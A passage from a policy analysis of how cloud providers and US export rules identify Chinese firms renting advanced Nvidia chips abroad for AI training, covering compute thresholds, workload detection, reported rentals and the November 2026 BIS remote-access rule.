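To catch the parts of a divided run, providers would have to record jobs well below 10²⁶ operations. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴, which is about what 325 H100s do in 90 days at 40 percent of peak. This lower threshold would cover many more customers. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 customers renting barred chips, if all the chips are H100s running at 40 percent of peak for a year and the provider counts everything each customer does, the ten frontier developers would pass 10²⁶. About 200 customers would pass 10²⁴, and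 190 of those would be harmless. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they consider a missed frontier run much worse than an unnecessary inspection.

To compare records more privately, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two organisations find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A provider would learn that a customer close to the threshold was also using a lot of computing elsewhere, without seeing its competitor's customer list.

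Both versions depend on recognising when separate rentals belong to the same customer, which is difficult if a developer rents through several companies with hidden owners. They also need nearly every large provider to take part. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that all of them report, but Huawei's overseas cloud has no obvious reason to send its records to an American regulator. Seferis and Fist also have not tested their proposal on real workloads.

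Seferis and Fist's argument about data exchange is also weaker than it was. They reason that the parts of a divided run would still exchange noticeable amounts of data even if developers cut the traffic 1,000-fold. The participants in Covenant-72B cut theirs more than 4,000-fold, although that run used only about a 200th of 10²⁶ operations. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if frontier training needed almost no communication between sites.

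### Comparing the three methods

| Method | What the provider observes | Cost | Privacy | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | The model of chip a customer rents | Very low, since the order shows it | Needs nothing beyond the order | Restricts harmless users of barred chips and misses training on permitted ones |
| Compute count | Number and type of chips, hours and sometimes measured activity | Low for one provider, higher if providers combine records | Reveals how much each customer uses, possibly to a regulator | Confuses large inference services with training and misses divided runs |
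| Workload recognition | Chip activity, power draw and network traffic | Readings are cheap, but classifiers need labelled data, testing and staff | Reveals the kind of work, though not the code or data | Can mistake offline inference for training and much of reinforcement learning for inference |

A provider can combine these methods. In the invented example, exempting orders below 1,000 chips left ten frontier developers and 20 harmless services. If the provider then ran a classifier on those 30 customers, and the error rates Rahman and Tajdari found applied to each customer as a whole, it would probably recognise all ten developers and wrongly flag at most one service.

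Real results would be worse. Recommender services often retrain their models, so the classifier could correctly flag training that is far from the frontier. Nobody has published error rates for clusters of this size. But most of the improvement over a plain chip-type filter comes from counting chips, which the provider already does for billing. Even without a classifier, its staff would have only 30 customers to ask about their work.

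## What Chinese companies are reported to have rented

Cloud providers don't publish lists of the foreign customers who rent barred chips. Most of what the public knows about these customers comes from journalists, who have described a series of deals by Chinese companies and universities since 2024. Their reports are usually better evidence of which chips a customer rented than of how it used them.

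### INF Tech and what 2,300 chips can do

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that it was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) through a company in Jakarta. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that need a licence for most American goods, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

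PC Gamer reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how Nvidia chips reached the company. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought the chips from Nvidia and sold 32 racks of 72 GPUs each, 2,304 in total, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese firm that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

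A chip-type filter would have covered this rental under any of the definitions of "barred" discussed above, but it might not have stopped anything important. Tan uses INF Tech to argue that individual renters may be less of a problem than the market as a whole, because 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude fewer" than a company would need to train a new one.

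The arithmetic only partly supports this. At 40 percent of peak speed, 2,304 chips as fast as the B200 perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The table shows how long these chips would take to match the training compute of four models. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time on INF Tech's chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 18 days |
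| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 56 days |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 16 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 years |

Tan is about right if "frontier" means the largest runs. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days would take roughly 71,000 of these chips, 31 times as many as INF Tech had. But 2,300 of them could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, in under four months, or repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in less than three weeks. "Enough to fine-tune" therefore greatly understates what the cluster could do. The Indian-language fine-tuning job described earlier would take it about ten hours.

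According to Tan's account of the Journal's reporting, INF Tech actually used the chips to train AI systems for financial and scientific applications. There is no public evidence of a run on the scale of GPT-4. The company seems to have done smaller-scale training, which would make this case a false positive if the filter is meant to identify frontier training.

### Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba

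Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. The original Financial Times report, quoted in part by Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, was more cautious. It said the provider, Datasection, had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter said the customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Tencent may therefore have had access to considerably fewer than 15,000 chips.

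Barron's also named Tencent, citing a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* summarises that report and places the chips in Osaka and Sydney. Datasection has never confirmed the name. Its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. Nvidia responded that the export rules "by design" allow approved firms to build and run clouds outside controlled countries.

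Datasection names the intermediary in its accounts as NauNau Japan, a Tokyo company. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that NauNau Japan provided 30.5 billion yen in the year to March 2026, nearly all of Datasection's revenue from AI infrastructure. Datasection describes the end customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers.

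Under a filter that covered only Chinese customers, Datasection would have to look past this Japanese intermediary to know whether to refuse the order.

It is unclear what Tencent runs on the chips. Together, all 15,000 could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, though splitting a training run between Japan and Australia would be awkward. Tencent could also be using the chips to run finished models, or renting them out again through its own cloud business.

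A later report, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), cites the Financial Times on a much larger rental, Tencent's lease of 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle. These could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if they were H100s, or about 7 × 10²⁶, more than was used to train Grok 4, if they were B200s. This is the only rental with a published chip count that is clearly large enough for a training run at the current frontier. It is also large enough to run a very popular chatbot.

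Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, both seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they accessed remotely in Southeast Asia. This is the best public evidence that leading Chinese developers use rented chips for the kind of training that concerns the US government. But without the number of chips or the length of the runs, we can't tell whether the companies used as much compute as frontier developers or produced competitive models with less.

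ByteDance's main site appears to be a cluster it uses with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, treats this cluster as the biggest source of uncertainty in its count of Chinese rentals. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance worked with Nvidia through the provider Aolani Cloud.

Reuters found Singapore filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary had provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming company and spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia hardware, according to a New York Times investigation described in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*.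 US authorities have been investigating whether some of that hardware ended up in China. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips.

The filings show that Alibaba's subsidiary lent or invested money, not that it rented chips. The allegation against Megaspeed mixes renting chips to Chinese customers with shipping them to China. The filter would apply if Megaspeed rented out chips from a data centre in Malaysia, but shipping them to China would be smuggling, which no rule about cloud customers would have caught.

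### Small purchases by universities and laboratories

In 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents, which provide rare evidence about small customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports that at least 11 Chinese state-linked bodies had sought restricted US technology through the cloud over the previous year. Four named Amazon's cloud service as the provider and dealt with it through Chinese intermediaries.

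Some of the sums were small. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account with access to A100s and H100s for an unspecified project. At $3 per GPU-hour, a low price for Amazon, that would pay for eight H100s for about seven weeks. In that time they could perform roughly 1.3 × 10²² operations, about 1/250 of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. Zhejiang Lab considered spending about $25,800 while developing a language model called GeoGPT, but didn't go ahead.

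A filter would have refused both customers, and in both cases it would have been wrong about frontier training by a factor of thousands.

A much larger tender came from a research institute in Suzhou belonging to the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 cloud servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, slightly more than the total used to train DeepSeek-V3. A computing centre in Hefei supplied the servers, but the underlying cloud provider is unknown. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired nearly 200,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, so the chips may well have been in China all along, in which case an American filter would have had no effect.

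The US government put the university on the Entity List in May 2024 because of quantum computing work with possible military uses. The government might want to deny such a customer any powerful chip because of who the customer is, but a list of names would serve that purpose better than a list of chips.

Sichuan University's tender shows a different gap in a filter on chip rentals. The university sought 40 million tokens from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, meaning it would pay to send text to a finished model and receive answers. The model presumably runs on barred chips, but the university wouldn't be renting them, so the filter wouldn't apply.

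### Moonshot AI

Reports about Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, show how hard it is to establish what a rental is for, even when several journalists and a government are investigating.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. He also said he had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that month. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not comment.

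The legal position depends on what "acquired" means here, because only a sale would clearly have needed a licence. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe* describes the same allegation as one of remote access. Kratsios presumably had access to intelligence, but he was also a party to the dispute, and he said only "probably" about training.

In November, CNBC reported that Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. Two of its sources said the company mainly wanted them for inference, and another knew of some interest in training. None said Moonshot had reached a deal. The inference explanation is plausible because Moonshot had temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after the K3 launch to keep enough computing capacity for existing ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*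 adds that China had been blocking H200 imports at its border, which would have made overseas rentals more attractive.

But 8,000 chips could train a model too, and a developer can switch between the two uses during a contract. Even if Moonshot told a provider its plans honestly, those plans might have changed six months later.

Bloomberg found a smaller deal in documents filed with Beijing regulators. They show that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, valued at 432 million yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. At eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, enough for experiments or reinforcement learning but far too few for a frontier training run.

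The valuation is oddly high, at about $2 million per server. Datasection agreed in May to pay $325 million for 635 servers with the same chips, or about $510,000 each. One possible explanation is that Moonshot's servers were already in China, where Downing reports black-market prices of up to $2.8 million for a B300 rack. The price isn't enough to confirm this, but if it is true, a filter on foreign clouds would have missed the deal.

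Moonshot also signed a $150 million contract for B300s in Indonesia, then abandoned it after the US announced its new rule on remote access. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) attributes this to a report in The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, compared with a typical 15 percent. At the prices Datasection and Indosat paid for their hardware, $150 million would buy about 2,300 to 3,500 chips, but how many Moonshot would have rented depends on the contract's length.

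The table puts the larger cases on the same scale, assuming 40 percent of peak and treating every Blackwell chip as a B200.

| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | Reported use | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell | Training for finance and science | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | Up to 15,000 Blackwell | Unclear | Up to 1 × 10²⁶ |
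| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | 100,000 GPUs | Unclear | 3 × 10²⁶ if H100s |
| ByteDance and Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Number unknown | Training their leading models | No estimate |
| Suzhou institute | Hefei computing centre | 4,000 A100 | Undisclosed | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Moonshot, August contracts | Location unclear | 256 B300 | Unclear | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Moonshot, European talks | Europe, no deal reported | 8,000 or more Blackwell | Mainly inference | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |

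### How much Chinese companies rent in total

There are two public estimates of how many chips Chinese companies rent in total. Both are in H100-equivalents, so a chip with 2.5 times an H100's peak speed counts as 2.5.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in data centres outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The first figure is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random values from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. The simulation covered clusters that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia and rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres, with a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The median is more than a third of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China can use in total, and more than its estimate for Chinese-made chips (904,000).

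In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) set lower and upper bounds instead. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, then removed those that went to China or to companies that don't rent out computing, and those reserved for American frontier developers. Further sorting left about 9 million, the most that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound.

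The two estimates agree reasonably well, but they rely on much of the same press coverage, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and also arrived at 2.8 million. That supports the total but not the share that comes from rentals, and ChinaTalk concedes that both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

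The deals with a published chip count and a signed contract make up only 4 percent of ChinaTalk's median estimate. INF Tech's chips, all of Datasection's 15,000 and Moonshot's 256 come to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Tencent's lease from Oracle would add between 100,000 and 250,000, depending on the chip. Much of the rest depends on guesses about the size of clusters such as the one in Johor, and on the multiplier.

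ChinaTalk plays down its own number by saying that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably prevents Chinese companies from using these chips for large-scale training. This is probably wrong, because the chips exchange updates with one another inside the data centre during training, and the developer in Beijing only has to upload the data and download the results. A reader made a similar objection under the article and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. ChinaTalk's claim is also hard to reconcile with Tan's account of ByteDance and Alibaba.

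A million H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, enough for six runs the size of Grok 4's. How many such runs Chinese companies could carry out depends on how many of the chips are in large clusters, which neither estimate shows.

### Which rentals become known

These cases are not a representative sample of the filter's future customers, because nearly all of them made the news for involving barred chips. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 permitted A10s in Singapore would attract little attention, so we can't estimate from press reports how much training the filter would miss. The closest exception is a purchase rather than a rental. The Standard mentions that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion, which Downing describes as compliant with the export rules.

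The customers are also all Chinese. A filter that covered every foreign customer might mostly affect hospitals, film studios and universities in friendly countries, which investigative reporters have no reason to count.

Large rentals are also more likely to be reported. A $1.2 billion contract appears in a listed company's accounts, and 32 racks of Blackwell chips leave a trail of invoices, but a start-up that rents eight H100s with a credit card leaves almost no record for journalists to find. Press reports therefore probably overstate the share of Chinese renters who are large enough to train a frontier model, though they may give a fair picture of where most of the chips are.

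Some large rentals stay hidden too. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The US government doesn't seem to have known either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was still mapping the overseas rentals in August. By November, smaller Chinese laboratories were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia because they feared tighter restrictions, according to Reuters' sources. Small customers like these are the hardest to count from public records. Reuters could find Shenzhen University's $28,000 account only because Chinese public bodies, unlike private companies, have to publish their tenders.

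## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Most of the large rentals that journalists have described would now need a US government licence. On 19 November 2026, BIS put into force an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. An interim final rule takes effect before the public comments on it, and the comment period for this one runs until mid-January 2027. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, concerns foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China and some other countries.

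The provision covers only barred chips, which makes it the first large application in law of the idea behind the chip-type filter. But BIS evidently didn't think chip type was enough, and added a minimum quantity and a condition about who the customer is. It did not add a requirement to show that the customer is training a model.

### Two earlier attempts

The Biden administration had tried a much broader rule in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit for small orders as 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large American and allied cloud companies could get a single authorisation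 to build data centres around the world, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries.

Companies were supposed to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule by 15 May 2025. That month, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it issued related guidance. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud provider would use their chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS worried that such a model might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained one could end up on the Entity List.

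This guidance was hard to apply because it targeted training. A supplier had to find out whether its customer's customer was training a model and then guess what the model might be used for. The November rule avoids both problems. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its controls on model weights (a finished model's parameters). BIS kept the provision that extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made advanced chips derived from American technology, wherever they go.

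### The conditions for a licence

Section 744.24 applies to whoever ships the hardware to a foreign country or transfers it within one. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that a covered item is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of access to or for a restricted-country company.

The rule covers items in entries 3A090 and 4A090, except separately sold memory, plus some related equipment, software and technology. This includes the same eight of the twelve chips compared earlier, from the L4 to the B200, but not the A10, V100 or H20. The exceptions that make it easier to sell an L40 or an RTX 4090 don't apply here, because the new section allows no licence exceptions unless BIS says otherwise. US export rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, such as American chips in a server built elsewhere, but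 Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers can't rely on this if anyone in the chain knows about the restricted use.

The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. The rule also counts "linked" sites together. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes these as sites that use a network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. They don't need a physical cable between them. If a provider runs 500 H100s in Singapore and 500 in Johor as one service, a Chinese customer with access to all of them has access to 1,000. Large clouds usually connect their sites in roughly this way, so Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing they offer restricted-country customers from the rest.

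Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips. It doesn't account for how long the chips are used, so the threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but not how much it computes in total. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 757 H100s for ten years doesn't, even though it could perform nearly 10²⁶ operations in that time at 40 percent of peak speed.

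A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. A German hospital or a Brazilian film studio could therefore rent any number of barred chips without triggering this provision. This limit alone excludes many harmless customers whom a filter on every foreign customer would catch.

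The words "to or for" extend the rule to intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists three situations that BIS includes: a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a company from a restricted country, helps to train them, or provides models to such a company. A Singapore start-up that trains a model under contract for a firm in Beijing falls under the first.

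The third situation covers much more than training. Suppose a French developer runs a chatbot on 20,000 H100s in Frankfurt and a Chinese bank subscribes to it. The bank's employees use the chips indirectly and share them with everyone else using the chatbot at the time. The sensible reading is that only the capacity serving the bank counts, which would probably be a handful of chips. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that companies will have to devise their own way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. That could be quite hard for a shared service.

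### What a supplier has to know

"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't escape the rule by not asking questions. BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers and to be able to produce that information later. These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control from restricted countries. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to have known of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

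In effect, a server maker that sells to a Malaysian data centre has to know who the data centre's customers are. The National Law Review reports that BIS wants ownership checks so that companies cannot avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

It is less clear how much ownership matters. Most of the law firms say that the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a broader requirement that also covers companies owned or controlled by people or organisations in restricted countries. The difference matters for a company that moves its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore but keeps its Chinese shareholders. On the narrower reading, the ownership checks would reveal the company's link to China, but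 a licence wouldn't necessarily be required.

A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the buyer in writing that using the chips to give restricted-country companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP requires BIS's permission. This duty covers ordinary sales too, so a data centre in Norway with no Chinese customers should receive the same warning. The warning makes it harder for an operator to claim later that it hadn't heard of the rule.

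The supplier does not have to establish what the customer does with the chips unless it wants to use the exception for recommender systems. BIS has replaced a difficult technical question about workloads with questions about companies' ownership and contracts, which are also difficult.

### How much computing the threshold allows

The National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 574 of AMD's MI325Xs to exceed 12 million TPP. It takes five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, which has 72 B200s per rack. The same calculation gives about 2,400 A100s or 6,200 L4s. A Chinese video company could therefore use several thousand L4s abroad without anyone needing a licence, which solves much of the problem the L4 causes for a filter based only on chip type.

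For chips such as the H100, dividing the aggregate TPP by 16 gives the peak speed at 16-bit precision, in trillions of operations a second:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second

At 40 percent of that peak, a customer exactly at the threshold performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 is more than 200 times that 90-day total, and this customer would need about 53 years to match it. But the customer could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in a little over four months and LongCat-2.0's in about 13 months.

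The threshold would be far too low if its only purpose were to find runs as large as Grok 4's. A lower threshold is easier to justify if BIS also cares about capable models that take much less compute, developers who divide their runs, and inference. The threshold is also inexpensive to reach. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, 758 H100s cost about $3.3 million for 90 days.

The table gives the aggregate TPP of several clusters discussed earlier. It compares only their size, since DeepSeek's and MiniMax's chips, and possibly others, were not in foreign data centres.

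| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, roughly what Shenzhen University's budget would cover | 130,000 | 0.01 |
| MiniMax's reinforcement learning for M1, 512 H800s | 8.1 million | 0.7 |
| Moonshot's August contracts, 256 B300s | 13.8 million | 1.2 |
| Suzhou institute's tender, 4,000 A100s | 20 million | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3's training cluster, 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
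| INF Tech, 2,304 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent through Datasection, up to 15,000 Blackwell chips | 540 million | 45 |
| Tencent through Oracle, 100,000 GPUs | 1.6 billion if H100s | 130 |

Tencent would pass the threshold with just over 2 percent of Datasection's chips, so the uncertainty about how many it uses does not matter here. INF Tech is also far above the threshold, although the reported use was modest. The rule therefore repeats the filter's likely mistake about INF Tech, if the aim is to identify frontier training. It corrects the mistake about Shenzhen University.

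Moonshot's 256 B300s exceed the threshold because of how BIS scores chips. The National Law Review puts the B300's TPP at 54,000, 50% more than the B200's. Most of the increase comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for inference. The two chips have about the same peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Clusters of 223 B300s and 758 H100s both just exceed the threshold, but the B300s could do only about two-thirds as much 16-bit training. If chipmakers keep concentrating on low-precision arithmetic, a fixed TPP limit will allow less and less conventional training.

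Many harmless users are still above the quantity threshold. If all the customers in the invented example were Chinese companies renting H100s, 30 would be above it, the same 30 that would remain restricted if orders below 1,000 chips were exempt. Twenty of those 30 are harmless, though some of them could use the exception for recommender systems.

WilmerHale point out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice the new threshold of 12 million TPP without a licence, and expect the new threshold to affect more companies. But the two figures measure different things. The old limit applied to shipments to recipients of many nationalities. A Polish university that bought 5,000 H100s would have exceeded it, but the new threshold affects that university only if it passes the computing power on to a restricted-country company.

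Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the rule also doesn't make clear whether to add up the computing power that several restricted-country companies use in the same data centre. For example, three unrelated Chinese start-ups that rent 300 H100s each have 4.7 million TPP apiece but 14.2 million together. Adding them up makes sense if the rule is meant to limit the total American computing power that reaches Chinese companies, but it makes little sense for identifying training unless the companies are working together.

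### Chips that are already installed

A rule that covered only new shipments would not have affected the hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies probably already rent, so BIS treats a change of use as a transfer. If a data centre in Thailand buys H100s for local customers and later offers 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS regards the change as a transfer within Thailand that needs a licence, even though the chips don't move. Whichever company has the chips must get the licence, even if it had no part in importing them.

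The new rule is a big departure from the 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity is not an export. Jones Day conclude that the United States now requires licences "based on services provided through the use of items", which the opinion seemed to rule out. However, the rule doesn't openly overturn the opinion, and a Chinese company can still rent ordinary servers or a few barred GPUs.

Data centres that already supplied a significant volume of computing to restricted-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Filing an application by then isn't enough. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", so it could have trouble buying more American chips. That is a serious threat to a company that depends on replacing its GPUs every few years, even if American courts can't enforce the rule against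 it.

This deadline is poorly drafted. BIS doesn't define "significant volume" in this part of the rule, though it presumably means more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale add that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no reply.

BIS will consider applications case by case. It hasn't published the factors it will weigh, but case-by-case review at least implies that it is willing to grant some licences. Katten confirm that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still face a stricter presumption of denial. Renting chips therefore remains easier than buying them, although BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as aligning remote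 access with physical shipments ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). This difference is reasonable if BIS attaches conditions that only a cloud provider can enforce, such as a limit on the customer's total use.

The rule also now requires suppliers to get a licence to send barred chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips' use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month. Oracle could therefore expand in Johor without a licence for each shipment, but it would still come under the data-centre provision if it gave ByteDance more than 12 million TPP. BIS says it may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

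### Recommender systems

Only one exception depends on the customer's activity. It covers commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. BIS judged that the systems behind online shops and social media feeds don't pose the same security threat. The systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. Anyone relying on the exception must tell BIS the name of the restricted-country company, how much aggregate TPP it receives and what due diligence checks the supplier made.

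The exception excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video, software or other new content, and any system that incorporates a model that does so. An online shop's system for suggesting shoes qualifies unless it also writes a sentence about why the customer might like them. A recommender that uses a generative language model to interpret product descriptions also seems to be excluded, even if shoppers never see any generated text.

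Requiring exclusive use also fits badly with how companies run their computers. In Alibaba's shared cluster, recommenders ran on the same types of chip as chatbots and other models. To qualify for the exception, a company like that would have to set aside chips for recommendations alone and leave them idle when demand fell. Running the recommenders on permitted chips such as the A10 would be simpler.

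The definition isn't limited to running a finished recommender, so retraining one on recent purchases presumably qualifies too. The exception therefore separates one kind of AI from another rather than training from inference, and a provider that wanted to check a customer's claim would need to know what the model produces. Chip activity and power readings are poorly suited to this, since a recommender and a small language model may produce similar readings during training. The provider would probably rely on the contract and what the customer says.

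The rule also contradicts itself on data centres serving recommender systems. According to Katten, the preamble (the explanation that BIS publishes with a rule) says at one point that they may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. The regulation exempts them without a time limit, and BIS's own summary says the requirement "will not apply" to them. Courts usually give the regulation more weight than the preamble, and it would be strange to write an exception that lasted only as long as the transition period everyone else gets. Katten still recommend confirming with BIS before relying on the exemption.

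### The claim about rentals before November

BIS says that section 744.23, a provision from 2023, already controlled rentals of more than half of a data centre's computing power. The provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country, and BIS now reads this as including an "exclusive or primary" remote user. BIS encourages companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

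If a data centre buys 2,000 GPUs because one Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them for five years, BIS could plausibly argue from the wording that the chips are for that company.

But the history weakens BIS's case. The provision didn't say that "for an entity" included renting, and since 2009 the agency had advised that computing capacity was a service outside the regulations. Its guidance of May 2025 called training for Chinese companies a warning sign of possible military uses, an odd description if those rentals already needed a licence. WilmerHale also note that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because officials thought they needed a new statute to control remote access. In a client alert, Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

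The 50 percent test and the 12 million threshold catch different rentals. A Chinese company that uses 600 of a small data centre's 1,000 H100s has 60 percent of the computing power but only 9.5 million TPP. One that uses 49,000 of 100,000 H100s has under half of the total but about 65 times the TPP threshold. A rule based only on shares would let the largest data centres rent out the most computing power, so it would be poorly suited to identifying big training runs.

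Nvidia uses the same 50 percent threshold in its own sales policy. That policy alone would still allow very large rentals in very large data centres, so it can't replace the checks that section 744.24 requires, and a supplier that complies with it may still need a licence.

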